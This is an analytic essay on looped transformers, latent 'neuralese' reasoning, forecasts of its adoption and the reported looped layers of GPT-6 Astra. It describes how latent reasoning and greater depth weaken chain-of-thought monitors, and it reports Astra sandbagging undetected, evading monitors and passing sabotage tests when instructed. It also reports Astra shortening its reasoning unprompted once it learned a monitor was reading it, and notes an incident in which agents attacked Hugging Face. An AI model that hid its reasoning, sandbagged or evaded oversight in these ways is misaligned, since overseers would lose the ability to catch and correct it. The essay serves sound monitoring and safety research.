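Ouro can't simply loop longer when a problem is hard. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, its larger reasoning model scored 76% with the four loops it was trained on and 39% with eight. Huginn tolerates a wider range because its training varied the number of loops. A developer who wanted hundreds of loops would probably have to train for them, and Ouro's early trouble training with eight suggests this wouldn't be easy.

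### What a loop is worth at equal cost

A company with a fixed budget for its next model needs to know how a looped model compares with an ordinary one that costs the same. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this with 116 training runs. In each model, every token passed through 20 layers in total. The ordinary model had 20 different layers, and the looped models reached 20 by repeating a smaller block two, four or eight times.

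The paper summarises the result as an effective size, *N*(once) + *r*^φ × *N*(looped), where *N*(once) is the number of parameters in the blocks that run once, *N*(looped) is the number in the looped block, and *r* is the number of loops. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the repeats would add nothing. The measured value was 0.46, so a block run four times is equivalent to about 1.9 different blocks.

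A looped model might have 200 million parameters that run once and another 200 million that run four times. It would predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 200 + 1.9 × 200 = 580 million parameters, but training it would take as much compute as training an ordinary model with 200 + 4 × 200 = 1,000 million. A company with plenty of memory would do better to train the ordinary billion-parameter model.

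With equal training computation, models with four loops had prediction errors 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher, meaning they gave the correct next token about 5% to 8% less probability on average. The gap was 0.061 nats in a later pair of runs with roughly 20 times as much computation, so the disadvantage didn't shrink with scale over that range. In small experiments reported in an appendix to the Ouro paper, looped models also scored lower throughout than ordinary models with a separate layer in place of each repeat. The difference was 2.5 percentage points at about 1.3 billion parameters and four loops.

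Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which looped models were worse than ordinary models at text prediction and factual knowledge, given equal computation, but matched or outperformed them on reasoning tests. A company that cares mainly about mathematics and code might accept that trade-off.

The value of a loop also depends on the training method. Tracing errors back through only the last few loops, as Huginn's training did, lowered φ to 0.38. Each loop contributed less, but total error still fell because the method helps training in other ways. Hyperconnections, which carry several residual streams side by side from loop to loop, raised φ to 0.65. The example model would then be equivalent to one with about 690 million parameters, still well short of the billion-parameter model it matches in compute. Design improvements could plausibly close more of the gap, and automated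 researchers do this kind of work in *AI 2027*.

*Parcae* (2026) also found that small looped models improve predictably with scale, but warns that the pattern might not hold for large ones. It adds that models trained with more loops need more loops in use to reach the same quality. Every extra loop makes users wait longer. *LoopCoder-v2* points out that in standard designs each loop also takes more memory, because the model stores separate activations for it. The added delay and memory use push commercial developers towards using few loops.

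### Reinforcement learning on looped models

*AI 2027* expects neuralese to become worthwhile as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training, so it matters whether reinforcement learning works on these designs. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Ouro and got no significant improvement. Their fast software for generating answers was built for a fixed number of layers, but Ouro sometimes stops early. When they fixed the number of loops at four, training ran normally but the model still didn't improve. They suspect that a small model had little left to gain after so much training on worked examples.

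*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports more success with a method that rewards Ouro's intermediate loops as well as its final output. The 2.6-billion-parameter model solved 26.7% of the 2026 AIME problems (eight of 30), while Qwen3-4B, trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning, solved 3.33% (one of 30). Zhu and colleagues had measured Qwen3-4B at 51.3% on the 2025 problems, which suggests that the newer experiment used much harsher test conditions, perhaps with less room to write. The result is encouraging for looped models, but it doesn't show that they would beat ordinary models that can write as much as they need.

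Many recent experiments are smaller still. Pathway's BDH-CQ, from August 2026, scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1's visual puzzles with 150 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the smaller Ouro model. A score like that can be remarkable for the model's size and still be far below what the largest models achieve.

### Between looping and AI 2027's design

Coconut is the closest of these prototypes to OpenBrain's design in *AI 2027*, but the evidence for it is weak. Reasoning in vectors helped on school mathematics, but it did worse than reasoning in text, and the gains were smaller in larger models. OpenBrain's Agent-3 also saves vectors from one task to the next, which none of the three prototypes does. The evidence for looped models is stronger. They can be trained on trillions of tokens and reason well for their size, although an ordinary model that uses the same compute still predicts text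 better. OpenAI's Astra is a looped model if the September 2026 "architecture rumors" that Raschka (2026) discusses in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* are right.

Looping alone adds fairly little unreadable computation. The larger Ouro model passes each token through 4 × 48 = 192 layers, about twice as many as Qwen3-235B. At five operations per layer, that makes 960 operations in a row, less than a tenth of the Aether essay's threshold for neuralese.

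Zhu and colleagues argue that a looped model's hidden steps are easier to trust than written reasoning. Each loop ends in a provisional prediction that people can read, and the predictions change between loops. When the smaller Ouro judged whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, only 36% of its answers after two loops matched its answers after four. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with models that settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. But an overseer who sees a provisional "yes" turn into "no" learns that the model changed its answer, not why, so the predictions would be of limited use for finding a plan.

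The two designs are also less distinct than their names suggest. Huginn normally starts its loops for each token from random noise. Geiping and colleagues instead started them from the final state of the previous token, which worked without retraining and saved one or two loops per token. This change carries a vector from one token to the next, alongside the text.

A method for saving memory in Ouro has a similar effect. Keeping separate activations for all four loops takes four times as much memory as an ordinary model needs, so Zhu and colleagues tried keeping only the fourth loop's activations while the model writes. The smaller model's score fell slightly on GSM8k, from 78.92% to 78.85%, and by two points on MATH500. But as in the Huginn variant with shared activations, the first loop on each new token now reads what the fourth loop stored for earlier tokens, so the unreadable chain can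 grow with the text.

Each token can add up to three loops of 24 layers, or 72 layers, to the longest unreadable chain. At five operations a layer, the chain would pass the Aether threshold after about 28 tokens. Ouro wasn't trained to use this path, and there is no evidence that it reasons along it, but a model that had the path throughout reinforcement learning might learn to. A developer who was only trying to save memory could build something much closer to *AI 2027*'s design, and an outsider who knew the number of loops but not which activations the model kept couldn't tell.

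## The dispute over when developers would adopt it

Researchers who had read the same papers on Coconut, Huginn and Ouro disagreed about whether a leading company would soon build something similar. The Aether essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* is the fullest account of that disagreement before September 2026. It gives six arguments for expecting developers to adopt neuralese within a few years and seven against, and its writer did not reach a confident view either way.

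The essay sets its threshold for neuralese at 10,000 sequential operations without passing through text. It adapts this from a definition by Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, who allowed 100,000 in his prediction market *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* If each forward pass contains 470 operations, as in Qwen3-235B, a latent chain crosses the essay's threshold after 22 vectors and Roger's after 213. In a companion market, *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test*, Roger gives an image generator with 100 layers that runs for 1,000 steps as an example of a system without a text bottleneck. His definition requires the text to be understandable to people but not honest, so a model that lied throughout its chain of thought would still count as reasoning in text.

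The essay gives six arguments for a transition. The main two are that a model loses information when it turns a vector into a token, and that reinforcement learning is growing. The essay also cites the many recent papers on recurrent models and the people who seem to think without words. It adds that a model able to reason both ways can do anything a text-only model can. The sixth argument is that training might find good reasoning procedures more easily in a model's weights than in its text. In the comments, the writer called this argument the "most handwavy" and wondered whether they should have left it out.

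Some of the seven objections would only delay neuralese, while others suggest that developers might never want it.

| Objection | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|
| Feeding vectors back makes training less parallel | Delay, until someone finds a cheaper method |
| Past attempts haven't produced a recurrent model that works at scale | Delay |
| Deeper models take longer to process each batch of training data | Delay, or shorter chains |
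| Models learn from human text, which favours reasoning in words | Delay if retraining is affordable, otherwise no adoption |
| People rely on words to think, perhaps for good reason | No adoption, because vectors would offer little |
| Developers and customers use readable reasoning | No adoption unless vectors offer more |
| Readable reasoning makes models safer | No adoption unless competition overrides safety |

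### How much the text bottleneck costs

The bandwidth calculation in AI 2027 counts everything a vector can hold, whether or not the next forward pass could use it. At each step, a model discards information when it reduces its final vector to a list of probabilities, and again when it picks one token and drops the rest of the list.

Much of the information lost in converting vectors to tokens may not matter, since the tokens might already capture the important distinctions between vectors. Passing only tokens from one pass to the next might even help, because the early layers can concentrate on grammar and basic features of the input if they don't also have to handle everything accumulated by the end of the previous pass. Eric Drexler has written about how neural networks could use vectors as a language. Drawing on his work, the essay replies that it would be strange if the best language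 for such networks consisted of symbols for the sounds of human speech.

Written symbols also stop small errors from growing. Suppose the toy model's first pass produces a vector that encodes 11.3 instead of 11. The second pass triples it and adds 7, which gives 40.9. That rounds to 41 instead of the correct 40. Writing "11" between the two passes would have removed the error. A model could learn to correct errors without words by keeping its vectors close to a fixed set of values. But as the essay points out, a model that needed to do this would gain less from giving up text.

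Evidence from people on whether reasoning needs words is mixed. Albert Einstein reported that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and one study found no correlation between damage to inner speech and patients' executive function or attention. That study had only 11 patients and tested inner speech through silent rhyming. Most people think in words, and many write things down when a problem gets long. We can't infer much from any of this about a system that learned to reason from text.

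*Reflections on Neuralese*, an online essay about Coconut, estimates the benefit more directly. It interprets the results as showing that, with Coconut, GPT-2 needed only a third to a tenth as many reasoning tokens for roughly the same performance. This overstates Coconut's performance on school mathematics, where it was faster than written reasoning but clearly less accurate.

### Whether reinforcement learning can train long chains

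According to the Aether essay, companies until recently used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that xAI had used equal amounts for the two. This shift is the best reply to the objection about parallel training, and AI 2027 also relies on it.

Even if training became affordable, it could still fail to teach a model to reason in long chains. Training corrects a mistake by tracing the error back through every step, and the signal can grow or shrink a little at each one. A signal that grows by 1% per step is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps, while one that shrinks by 1% per step falls to less than a 20,000th of its original size. Researchers have known about this instability for 30 years, and the essay argues that they would have found an easy solution by now if there were one. A developer can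 choose to trace errors back through only the last few steps, as Huginn's did, but the earlier steps then get no direct feedback on how they affected the result.

A commenter, williawa, pointed out an advantage of vectors that the essay had omitted. When a text-based model gets the right answer, simple reinforcement learning rewards every token in its chain of thought, including the useless ones. With a chain of vectors, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change to each vector would have affected the result, and adjust the model accordingly. The essay's writer agreed that this mattered but thought simple methods might also improve the feedback for text. The more precise feedback helps only if it isn't lost as it passes back through the chain, so the advantage is probably greatest on short chains, while the takeover scenarios depend on long ones.

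Long chains also slow training. Companies rarely train a model for more than six months, because they want to use the latest chips and methods. A model that takes 10 seconds to process a batch of data can get through about 1.6 million batches in that time. If deeper computation raises the time per batch to 30 seconds, it can get through only about 530,000. Larger batches make up some of the difference, but beyond a certain size they add little. Neuralese could still be worthwhile if the model learned more from each batch.

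Experiments hadn't settled the dispute by September 2026. Neither attempt at reinforcement learning on Ouro tested whether such training could teach a model to reason through hundreds of vectors in a row.

### The head start from human text

Models learn to reason from an enormous amount of human writing in which people spell out their steps. No comparable collection of reasoning in vectors exists. The Aether essay credits James Chua with the argument that natural language is therefore a strong local optimum, meaning that it works better than any similar method. A developer who moved away from it would have to accept worse results before finding something better.

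A model also has to produce essays, emails and code that people can use, so if it reasons in concepts far from human ones, it has to spend effort translating them. Concepts close to human ones are easy to translate, but using vectors to represent them is then less of an improvement over using words. The gain could still be large if the best concepts for reasoning are very different from ours and useful enough to justify the effort of translation.

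Developers can keep some of the head start by converting a model that already reasons in words, as in Coconut and CODI. But a model that learns to imitate English reasoning will probably keep many of the same concepts, and Coconut's gains shrank as the models got larger. The objection is strongest against a quick conversion late in training. A company that trained a model on vectors from the beginning could avoid much of the objection, but its pretraining would be slower.

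### Who uses readable reasoning

Readable reasoning has everyday uses besides catching a scheming model. When a model ignores an instruction, its chain of thought can show whether it misread the prompt or prioritized something else. Developers also use written reasoning to train models to follow safety rules, and OpenAI monitors its internal agents' reasoning for reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly.

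Commenters on the Aether essay thought it had understated these benefits. One argued that readable reasoning shows researchers where a model is weak, so they can design training to fix it. Another suggested letting a model edit its own chain of thought, for example by inserting a remark that it has made a mistake, and continue from there. If the new answer was better, the developer could train the model on the edited version. A neuralese model might eventually learn to examine its own vectors in a similar way, but that could be much harder.

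The argument is weaker for customers than for developers, because many customers never see a model's full reasoning. A company could keep offering them summaries after the model began reasoning in vectors. The summaries might be unreliable, but a customer who wants to know why a booking failed may be satisfied with one that is usually right. Developers have more to lose, since they use the readable reasoning to build the next model. This could delay neuralese even at a company that cared little about safety.

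### One large gain or many small ones

The Aether essay argues that developers may not switch to neuralese unless it offers a large improvement. Engineers have spent years making transformers efficient, and a very different design couldn't use most of that work. The software that lets a model use tools and write code might also need redesigning. On this view, neuralese would arrive through an obvious breakthrough, as it does in AI 2027.

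Unreadable reasoning could also arrive gradually. A developer might loop a few layers for a modest gain, increase the number of loops in the next model, and then let the loops share activations to save memory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten changes improves performance by 2% and hides 5% of the reasoning that was still visible. Together they improve performance by 22% and hide 40% of the reasoning. A developer that considered each change separately might accept all ten, although it would have refused them as a single proposal.

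Ouro's memory-saving method makes the gradual route more plausible. A developer could take a step like that without deciding to adopt neuralese, and without the large gain that, according to the essay, such a decision would require.

### What developers promised

In July 2025, three months after AI 2027 came out, Korbak and colleagues called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Kokotajlo and researchers from several leading developers co-wrote the paper as individuals, so it doesn't bind their employers. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it.

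On architecture, Korbak and colleagues asked only that developers consider whether to go ahead with a design whose reasoning people can't monitor, and that they explain the decision if they release the model. The explanation would go in the system card, the technical and safety report published with a model. They also warned that firm commitments to preserve chains of thought in their current form could hinder better safety methods. In a forum post about the paper, they presented readable reasoning as a medium-term measure that might not work for superintelligence. They hoped to extend the period in which people could use it to study capable models.

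OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests in 24 environments and found that monitors did much better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Monitorability also didn't fall much over two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs. These results were reassuring about ordinary reasoning models, but the paper didn't test models that could reason in vectors.

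The same research found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can nearly match a larger one that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. OpenAI called this extra computation a "monitorability tax" and said that developers might have to accept it to deploy future models safely. It asked the industry to preserve monitorability for as long as possible, but did not promise to avoid any particular architecture.

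OpenAI later said it would report monitorability in its system cards from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards, along with controllability, or how well a model can shape its own chain of thought when asked to. It also repeated its commitment not to directly train the chains of thought of its frontier models. A company could keep both promises and still give its next model a second channel made of vectors, because neither promise requires the model to reason in text.

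The industry came closest to a promise on architecture in January 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published an issue brief on chain-of-thought monitoring. The brief recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequential thought, until interpretability methods can provide similar insight. It gives the example of a developer turning down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It also states that other considerations may override its recommendations.

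The exception for interpretability could become important if latent reasoning can be monitored. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares written and latent reasoning on mathematics and question-answering tasks. It considers probes that look for patterns in a model's activations and tools that translate its vectors into words. Whether latent reasoning was harder to monitor depended on the task and the monitor. If this held for frontier models, developers could adopt neuralese without losing all oversight, and AI 2027 would be wrong about the consequences even if it were right about the technology.

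Monitoring a model that solves mathematics problems is much easier than catching one that is hiding a plan. *Reflections on Neuralese* explains one difficulty. Researchers have no dictionary that pairs vectors with English sentences, so they might train a translator to guess which prompt led to a given vector. But a model that intended to write secure code and one that intended to deceive the user could both have received the prompt "Please write me secure code", so even a perfect translator would give the same output for both. Other methods might tell the two models apart, but a developer would need to test those methods on models that were trying to deceive it.

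### Whether competition would override the promises

Critics doubted that any of these commitments would last if neuralese greatly improved performance. One commenter on the Aether essay expected every company, including Anthropic, to adopt neuralese once it made models meaningfully better and the immediate problems with their behaviour were under control. Williawa also thought companies were unlikely to give up better performance for safety or ease of use, but admitted this might be too cynical. The essay's writer expected developers to abandon readable reasoning fairly soon if neuralese proved much more capable, although the paper by Korbak and colleagues offered some hope.

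The wording of the Forum's recommendation supports the critics. The recommendation applies "all else equal", meaning when two designs perform about equally well, and its example involves a slight improvement. It is therefore weakest in the situation AI 2027 describes, where vectors bring a breakthrough.

A weak commitment could still make a difference if it delayed adoption by a year. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 needs only about four months of research with readable models, provided those models are good enough to do the work. Some people thought the stakes justified a much stronger commitment. Another commenter put the chance that alignment fails at 40–60%, or 60–80% if models stop reasoning in readable text. Someone who believed that would accept a large loss in performance to keep the reasoning readable, but a company might not if it expected its rivals to switch anyway.

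### What forecasters expected

If neuralese were delayed as much as the rest of AI 2027's scenario, the AI Futures Project's latest estimate of the pace would put it between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. Forecasting sites gave dates in the same range. Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) had a median of 19 June 2027 in August 2025, with 13 forecasters. The median had moved to 26 September 2027 by mid-October, with 46 forecasters, and to 1 December 2027 a month later. The question is about public release, and a company could use a model internally for months before that, so a December median is not far from AI 2027's original date.

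The markets on Manifold, where people bet play money, are more specific about what counts as neuralese. *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* covers the three to five best ("SOTA", or state-of-the-art) models, including those that companies use only internally for real work. *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* covers only the best model, which the market's creator will choose mainly by performance on reasoning tests. *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* is based on a prediction that Scott Alexander drew from AI 2027 and covers models with millions of users.

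| Market | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| At least one top model | A vector can pass through part of the network any number of times without becoming a token | December 2025: 38% by the start of 2027, 54% by the start of 2028, 87% by the start of 2030 |
| The best model | The model reuses its weights on a vector at least once with no text in between, so loops count | April 2026: 39% by the start of 2027, 57% by the start of 2028, 65% by the start of 2029 |
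| A model with millions of users | People can't follow its thinking, whatever the cause | February 2026: 70% by the end of 2030 |
| Early transformative AI (Roger) | The AI "primarily uses text", with at most 100,000 operations between passages through text | December 2025: 47% |

The same model could pass one of these tests and fail another. If the best model looped its layers twice, the second market would resolve to yes, but the first might not, because two loops are not "an arbitrary number of times". This distinction became important when reports about Astra appeared in September 2026. The third market would also count a model whose written reasoning had turned into gibberish, even if its architecture never changed. 1a3orn complained in a comment on that market that this made the boundary fuzzy.

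In the first market, the chance reached 50% at the start of July 2027, only a few months after AI 2027's date, but very few people were trading. In late October 2025, that market gave a 28% chance that at least one top model would use neuralese by the start of 2027. A companion market, *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?*, gave a 34% chance that all of them would. These can't both be right, because if all top models use neuralese, at least one does. The forecasts show that AI 2027's date wasn't an outlier, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

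The markets also moved in opposite directions. The forecast for a model with millions of users fell from 86% in November 2025 to 70% three months later. In Roger's market, the chance that early transformative AI would primarily use text fell from 56% in May 2025 to 47% in December, which suggests that its traders had become more inclined to expect neuralese. Roger's market had around ten traders and the other had about twenty, so a few bets could explain both changes.

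AI 2027 depends on neuralese arriving before automated research, whatever the date, and Roger's question comes closest to testing that. The question is how the first publicly announced AI to make AI progress 30 times faster will reason. At that speed, work that would have taken 300 days takes 10. In AI 2027, progress reaches roughly that speed between June and September, several months after OpenBrain adopts neuralese. Roger introduced the market because he thought the answer should affect which alignment research people prioritise.

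## GPT-6 Astra and its looped layers

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development". According to Hashim, the technique gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model but makes it somewhat harder to monitor.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X about four hours later. He said he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorability "kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which came out in 2023. He didn't deny that Astra loops some of its layers. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

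Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that OpenAI uses looping in part of the model. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This comes close to confirming that Astra uses looping, because limiting it implies using it. Pachocki also promised to share more details of the architecture later. In his reply, he did not say how many layers Astra has, how many times it runs them, or whether the loops share stored activations.

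### What "a factor of two" measures

Pachocki gave a ratio without either of the two depths behind it. Outsiders who knew the design could calculate them. Redwood Research, whose version of opaque serial depth builds on the one from Google DeepMind, gives an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth = layers × (4 × log₂(numbers per vector) + log₂(tokens of text) + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers (2¹³), processing a text of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Some changes to the model barely affect this depth, while others multiply it.

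| Change to the model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| None | 8,600 |
| Text twice as long | 8,700 |
| Vectors twice as wide | 9,000 |
| All layers run twice | 17,200 |
| Latent chain of 1,000 steps | 8,600,000 |

These steps are much smaller than those in the Aether essay, which counts five operations per layer and would give the same model a depth of 500. For this model, the essay's threshold of 10,000 operations corresponds to about 172,000 on Redwood's scale.

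Redwood defines depth by treating the whole model as a circuit. Each element combines two 32-bit numbers into one, and the circuit may have at most 10²⁶ elements. Without that limit, a circuit could replace long calculations with enormous tables of precomputed answers, and almost any model would look shallow. The circuit must also compute what the model computes, apart from small differences such as rounding, so a shallower model trained to match the original's test scores doesn't count.

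The measure has flaws. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, a very high depth because the model does long series of tiny calculations, which Redwood considers a fault in its definition of depth. Kimi-K3, another open model, also has a high depth for its number of layers, but in this case Redwood thinks the design is a real, if moderate, concern. No open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that. A long latent chain would be far outside this range, so the measure can still detect the change that the takeover scenarios describe.

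Pachocki's phrase, "the depth of the computation graph", sounds like a measure of the longest path through a whole text, but he may have meant the number of layers a single token passes through. The two measures give similar ratios for most designs, but the ratios differ if the loops share stored activations, as in one variant of Huginn. His figure rules out that design if it covers the longest path through a whole text, but not if it covers a single token.

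"Within a factor of two" could also mean no added depth. Redwood gives the example of a developer who replaces 120 layers with 60 layers that run twice. The new model has the same depth but needs about half as many parameters.

### Four layers that count as eight

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains Pachocki's argument with a model that has four layers. The first layer runs once, the middle two run three times, and the last runs once. Each token therefore passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, for a depth of 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 8. The looped model can do as many steps in a row as an ordinary eight-layer model, which a developer could always have built.

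Alexander applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's models. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96. OpenAI didn't disclose the number for GPT-4, so he supposes 120, and 180 for Astra. Nobody objected when the earlier models got deeper. Suppose an evil plot takes 1,000 layers of processing to work out. A model with 100 layers has to write down its progress after each tenth of the plot, and overseers have a chance to catch it each time. On this argument, the danger depends on how much processing a model can do between one written note and the next, whether the layers are new or repeated.

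The example also shows how doubling a model's depth would make the plot harder to detect. A model with a depth of 120 needs nine forward passes for the plot, so it leaves eight notes before it finishes. At a depth of 240, the maximum under Pachocki's figure if Alexander's guess for GPT-4 is right, it needs five passes and leaves four notes. If a monitor has a 30% chance of recognising the plot from any one note (an invented figure), it catches the first model 94% of the time and the second 76%.

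Shorter plans lose a larger share of their written notes when depth doubles. A plan that takes 200 layers of processing leaves one note at a depth of 120 and none at 240. At five operations per layer, 240 layers come to 1,200 operations, about an eighth of the Aether threshold, so Astra would be a long way from neuralese in the essay's sense. But the doubling isn't negligible, and Redwood compares it to years of ordinary growth because the depth of open models has barely increased recently.

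### Repeated layers and new ones

Alexander's equivalence applies to the longest calculation a model could do, and is less informative about which calculations it will do in practice. Repeating a layer gives a model more time to use the same knowledge, whereas adding a new layer also gives it room to store more. Alexander compares repeating a layer to letting a mathematician think for longer, and adding one to hiring a better mathematician. A looped model should therefore be weaker overall than an ordinary model of equal depth.

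A model that is weaker overall may still be as good or better at reasoning without written steps. In the Ouro team's arithmetic experiment, one small looped model did far better without written steps than an ordinary model of equal depth, though another looped design did no better. Still, two models of the same depth can differ a lot in how much multi-step reasoning they can do without writing it down, and this is the kind of reasoning monitors are meant to read.

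Depth is also easier to increase by looping than by adding layers. A developer who wants another 120 real layers has to train more parameters and find memory for them, while extra loops need no new parameters. A developer who varies the number of loops in training, as Huginn's did, can raise that number after training. Redwood asks companies to report the greatest depth they use in practice, and suggests that the greatest depth at which the model still works well would also be informative. These two figures could be far apart for a looped model, though they are nearly the same for an ordinary one.

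Cost limits the number of loops. Running a token through 240 layers takes about twice as much computation as running it through 120, so a budget that pays for 2,000 tokens of reasoning at the lower depth pays for only 1,000 at the higher one. A developer gets the best answers for its money at some intermediate number of loops. Alexander infers that OpenAI settled on perhaps two to four. Even at the best number, a looped model writes less text than an unlooped one for the same money.

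Alexander thinks current models can't learn to skip the text and loop until a problem is solved, largely because they learn how to reason from human writing. Looping therefore stays moderate only as long as this training problem remains unsolved.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

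OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three monitors by recall, the share of misbehaviour each one caught. One read only the model's input and chain of thought, another saw its actions and answers but not its chain of thought, and the third saw everything. In ordinary conditions, where nobody encouraged the model to hide anything, the chain-of-thought monitor caught a smaller share of misbehaviour than it had with earlier models, partly because Astra used fewer reasoning tokens and so gave the monitor less evidence. On some tasks, monitorability hardly changed.

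The most striking figures concern controllability. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives an example of the tests from a study published earlier in 2026, in which a model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports these success rates from the Astra tests:

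| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Until then, controllability had seemed reassuringly low. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored only 0.3%, though on chains of 10,000 characters, which are longer and harder to control. A model that can't avoid a word on request would probably also fail to hide a plan, though being able to avoid a word doesn't necessarily mean it could hide one.

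OpenAI also told Astra to evade its monitors. Under those instructions, the model could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, without being detected. When asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI describes the findings as "largely based on adversarial evaluations", meaning tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do when asked, but give little indication of how often it would try unprompted. Astra did show some unprompted evasion, sometimes shortening its reasoning after learning only that a monitor was reading it.

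The text bottleneck still seemed to hold for harder tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside text about something else. When Astra had to solve an unrelated mathematics problem covertly, it was always caught by a monitor that had access to everything and was checking for such problems. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. One would expect this of a model with limited depth. It also means that each increase in depth, from loops or new layers, would expand the range of tasks a model can do without visible reasoning.

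OpenAI responds to these concerns with its finding that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but fewer flags could mean either that Astra misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour, and the fall in monitorability makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

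The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra and found it much better than earlier GPT models at mathematics without a chain of thought. The institute warned that its estimate of this ability might be too high because similar problems could have appeared in the training data. It also didn't manage to complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when the model acts as an agent.

### Whether the loops caused the fall

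OpenAI's researchers said in September that the looped layers had not caused the drop in monitorability. Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper on monitoring, was then at OpenAI investigating the rise in controllability. He believed that the drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from the architecture or direct training on the chain of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) repeated that the company was gradually becoming less able to rely on monitoring, and gave causes that would also apply to a model without loops.

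An older result supports them. In the tests that The Decoder describes, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet controlled 36.1% of its chains of thought. Anthropic released that model in February 2025, long before anyone reported looped layers in a leading model, so high controllability probably doesn't require such layers.

Redwood Research calls the cause of Astra's decline unclear, but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being "a significant contributing factor". This is weak support, because the same evidence would also be consistent with a large effect from training. Still, depth is a plausible explanation, because a model that can do more within each forward pass relies less on its chain of thought. Shortening that chain of thought, or following odd instructions about how to write it, then harms the model's performance less. Korbak found that, across several generations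 of models, controllability was strongly correlated with how well they perform without a chain of thought.

In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki wrote with a large team. It looks at two rough indicators of monitorability: controllability and what a model can do without a chain of thought (CoT). According to its summary, "some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning", as does better text prediction. The summary doesn't name the changes, so it doesn't show that Astra's loops were among them. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to Astra and linked the loss of transparency partly to architectural decisions.

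This makes it harder to treat architecture as irrelevant, but it doesn't flatly contradict what Pachocki wrote in September, because a trend can have causes unrelated to architecture and still get worse when the architecture changes. None of these accounts includes a measurement of how much of Astra's decline, if any, came from looping.

The causes are hard to separate because several things changed at about the same time. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, figures that OpenAI released in November show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Looping can itself lower perplexity for a model of a given size, so some of the apparent improvement in pretraining may come from the architecture. A cleaner test would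 be to train two models, one with loops and one without, on the same data to the same perplexity, give them the same reinforcement learning, and compare how well monitors can read them. OpenAI could do this at a small scale, though the result might not apply to a model as large as Astra.

### The worry about precedent

Most of the alarm in September was about future models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He understood from the report that looping was limited, but his biggest concern was that OpenAI would increase it until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. He had just helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Pachocki's figure didn't fully reassure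 him.

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, was worried that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence, and that this would make the chain of thought impossible to monitor. His argument is about how easily OpenAI could make that change, so the present model's low depth doesn't answer it.

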